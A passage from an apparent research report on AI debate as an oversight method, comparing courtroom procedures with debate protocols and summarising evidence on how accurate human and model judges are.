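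Those percentages amount to about eight debates. If an extra round had corrected all eight and done no harm elsewhere, accuracy would have risen from 84 to about 90 per cent. The real benefit would probably be smaller, because some of these mistakes also had other causes, and some debate judges who stopped early with the right answer might have switched to a wrong one if they had read on. Khan and colleagues fixed their debates at three rounds partly to avoid early stopping. None of the 16 human debate judges who answered their survey reported usually deciding after the first round, but people may not notice when they decide.

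When a model receives the complete transcript, there is no early commitment to a story to prevent, and additional speeches may not help. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-Turbo became less accurate when debates went beyond two rounds, while GPT-4-Turbo stayed about as accurate. Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals from their debates and found no measurable change.

A block also only stops a debate judge from announcing her decision early. She can still settle on an answer during the opening speech and click through the rest, much as a juror can privately make up her mind while obeying the order not to discuss the outcome.

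In the table, "tested" means researchers compared debate judges with and without the procedure, or before and after it. "Partly tested" means they made this kind of comparison for a similar procedure, and "untested" means none of these debate studies reported one.

| Courtroom procedure | Counterpart in AI debate | Human debate judges | Model debate judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary instructions | Criteria before the speeches | Untested | Partly tested: example debates helped a strong model |
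| Notes | Claim-by-claim record | Untested | Untested |
| Written questions | Questions to the debaters | Tested: no gain | Tested: no gain, or lower accuracy |
| Mid-trial discussion | Panel talks between rounds | Untested | Untested |
| Deliberation | Panel talks after the debate | Tested: no gain from talking | Tested: varied panels of seven gained, forced consensus did harm |
| None | Pooled independent votes | Tested: accuracy rose | Tested: mixed results |
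| None | Both orders, with fresh debate judges | Untested as a remedy | Partly tested: swapping can reverse verdicts |
| Verdict only at the end | Verdict blocked until every speech is read | Untested | Partly tested: extra rounds gave no clear benefit |
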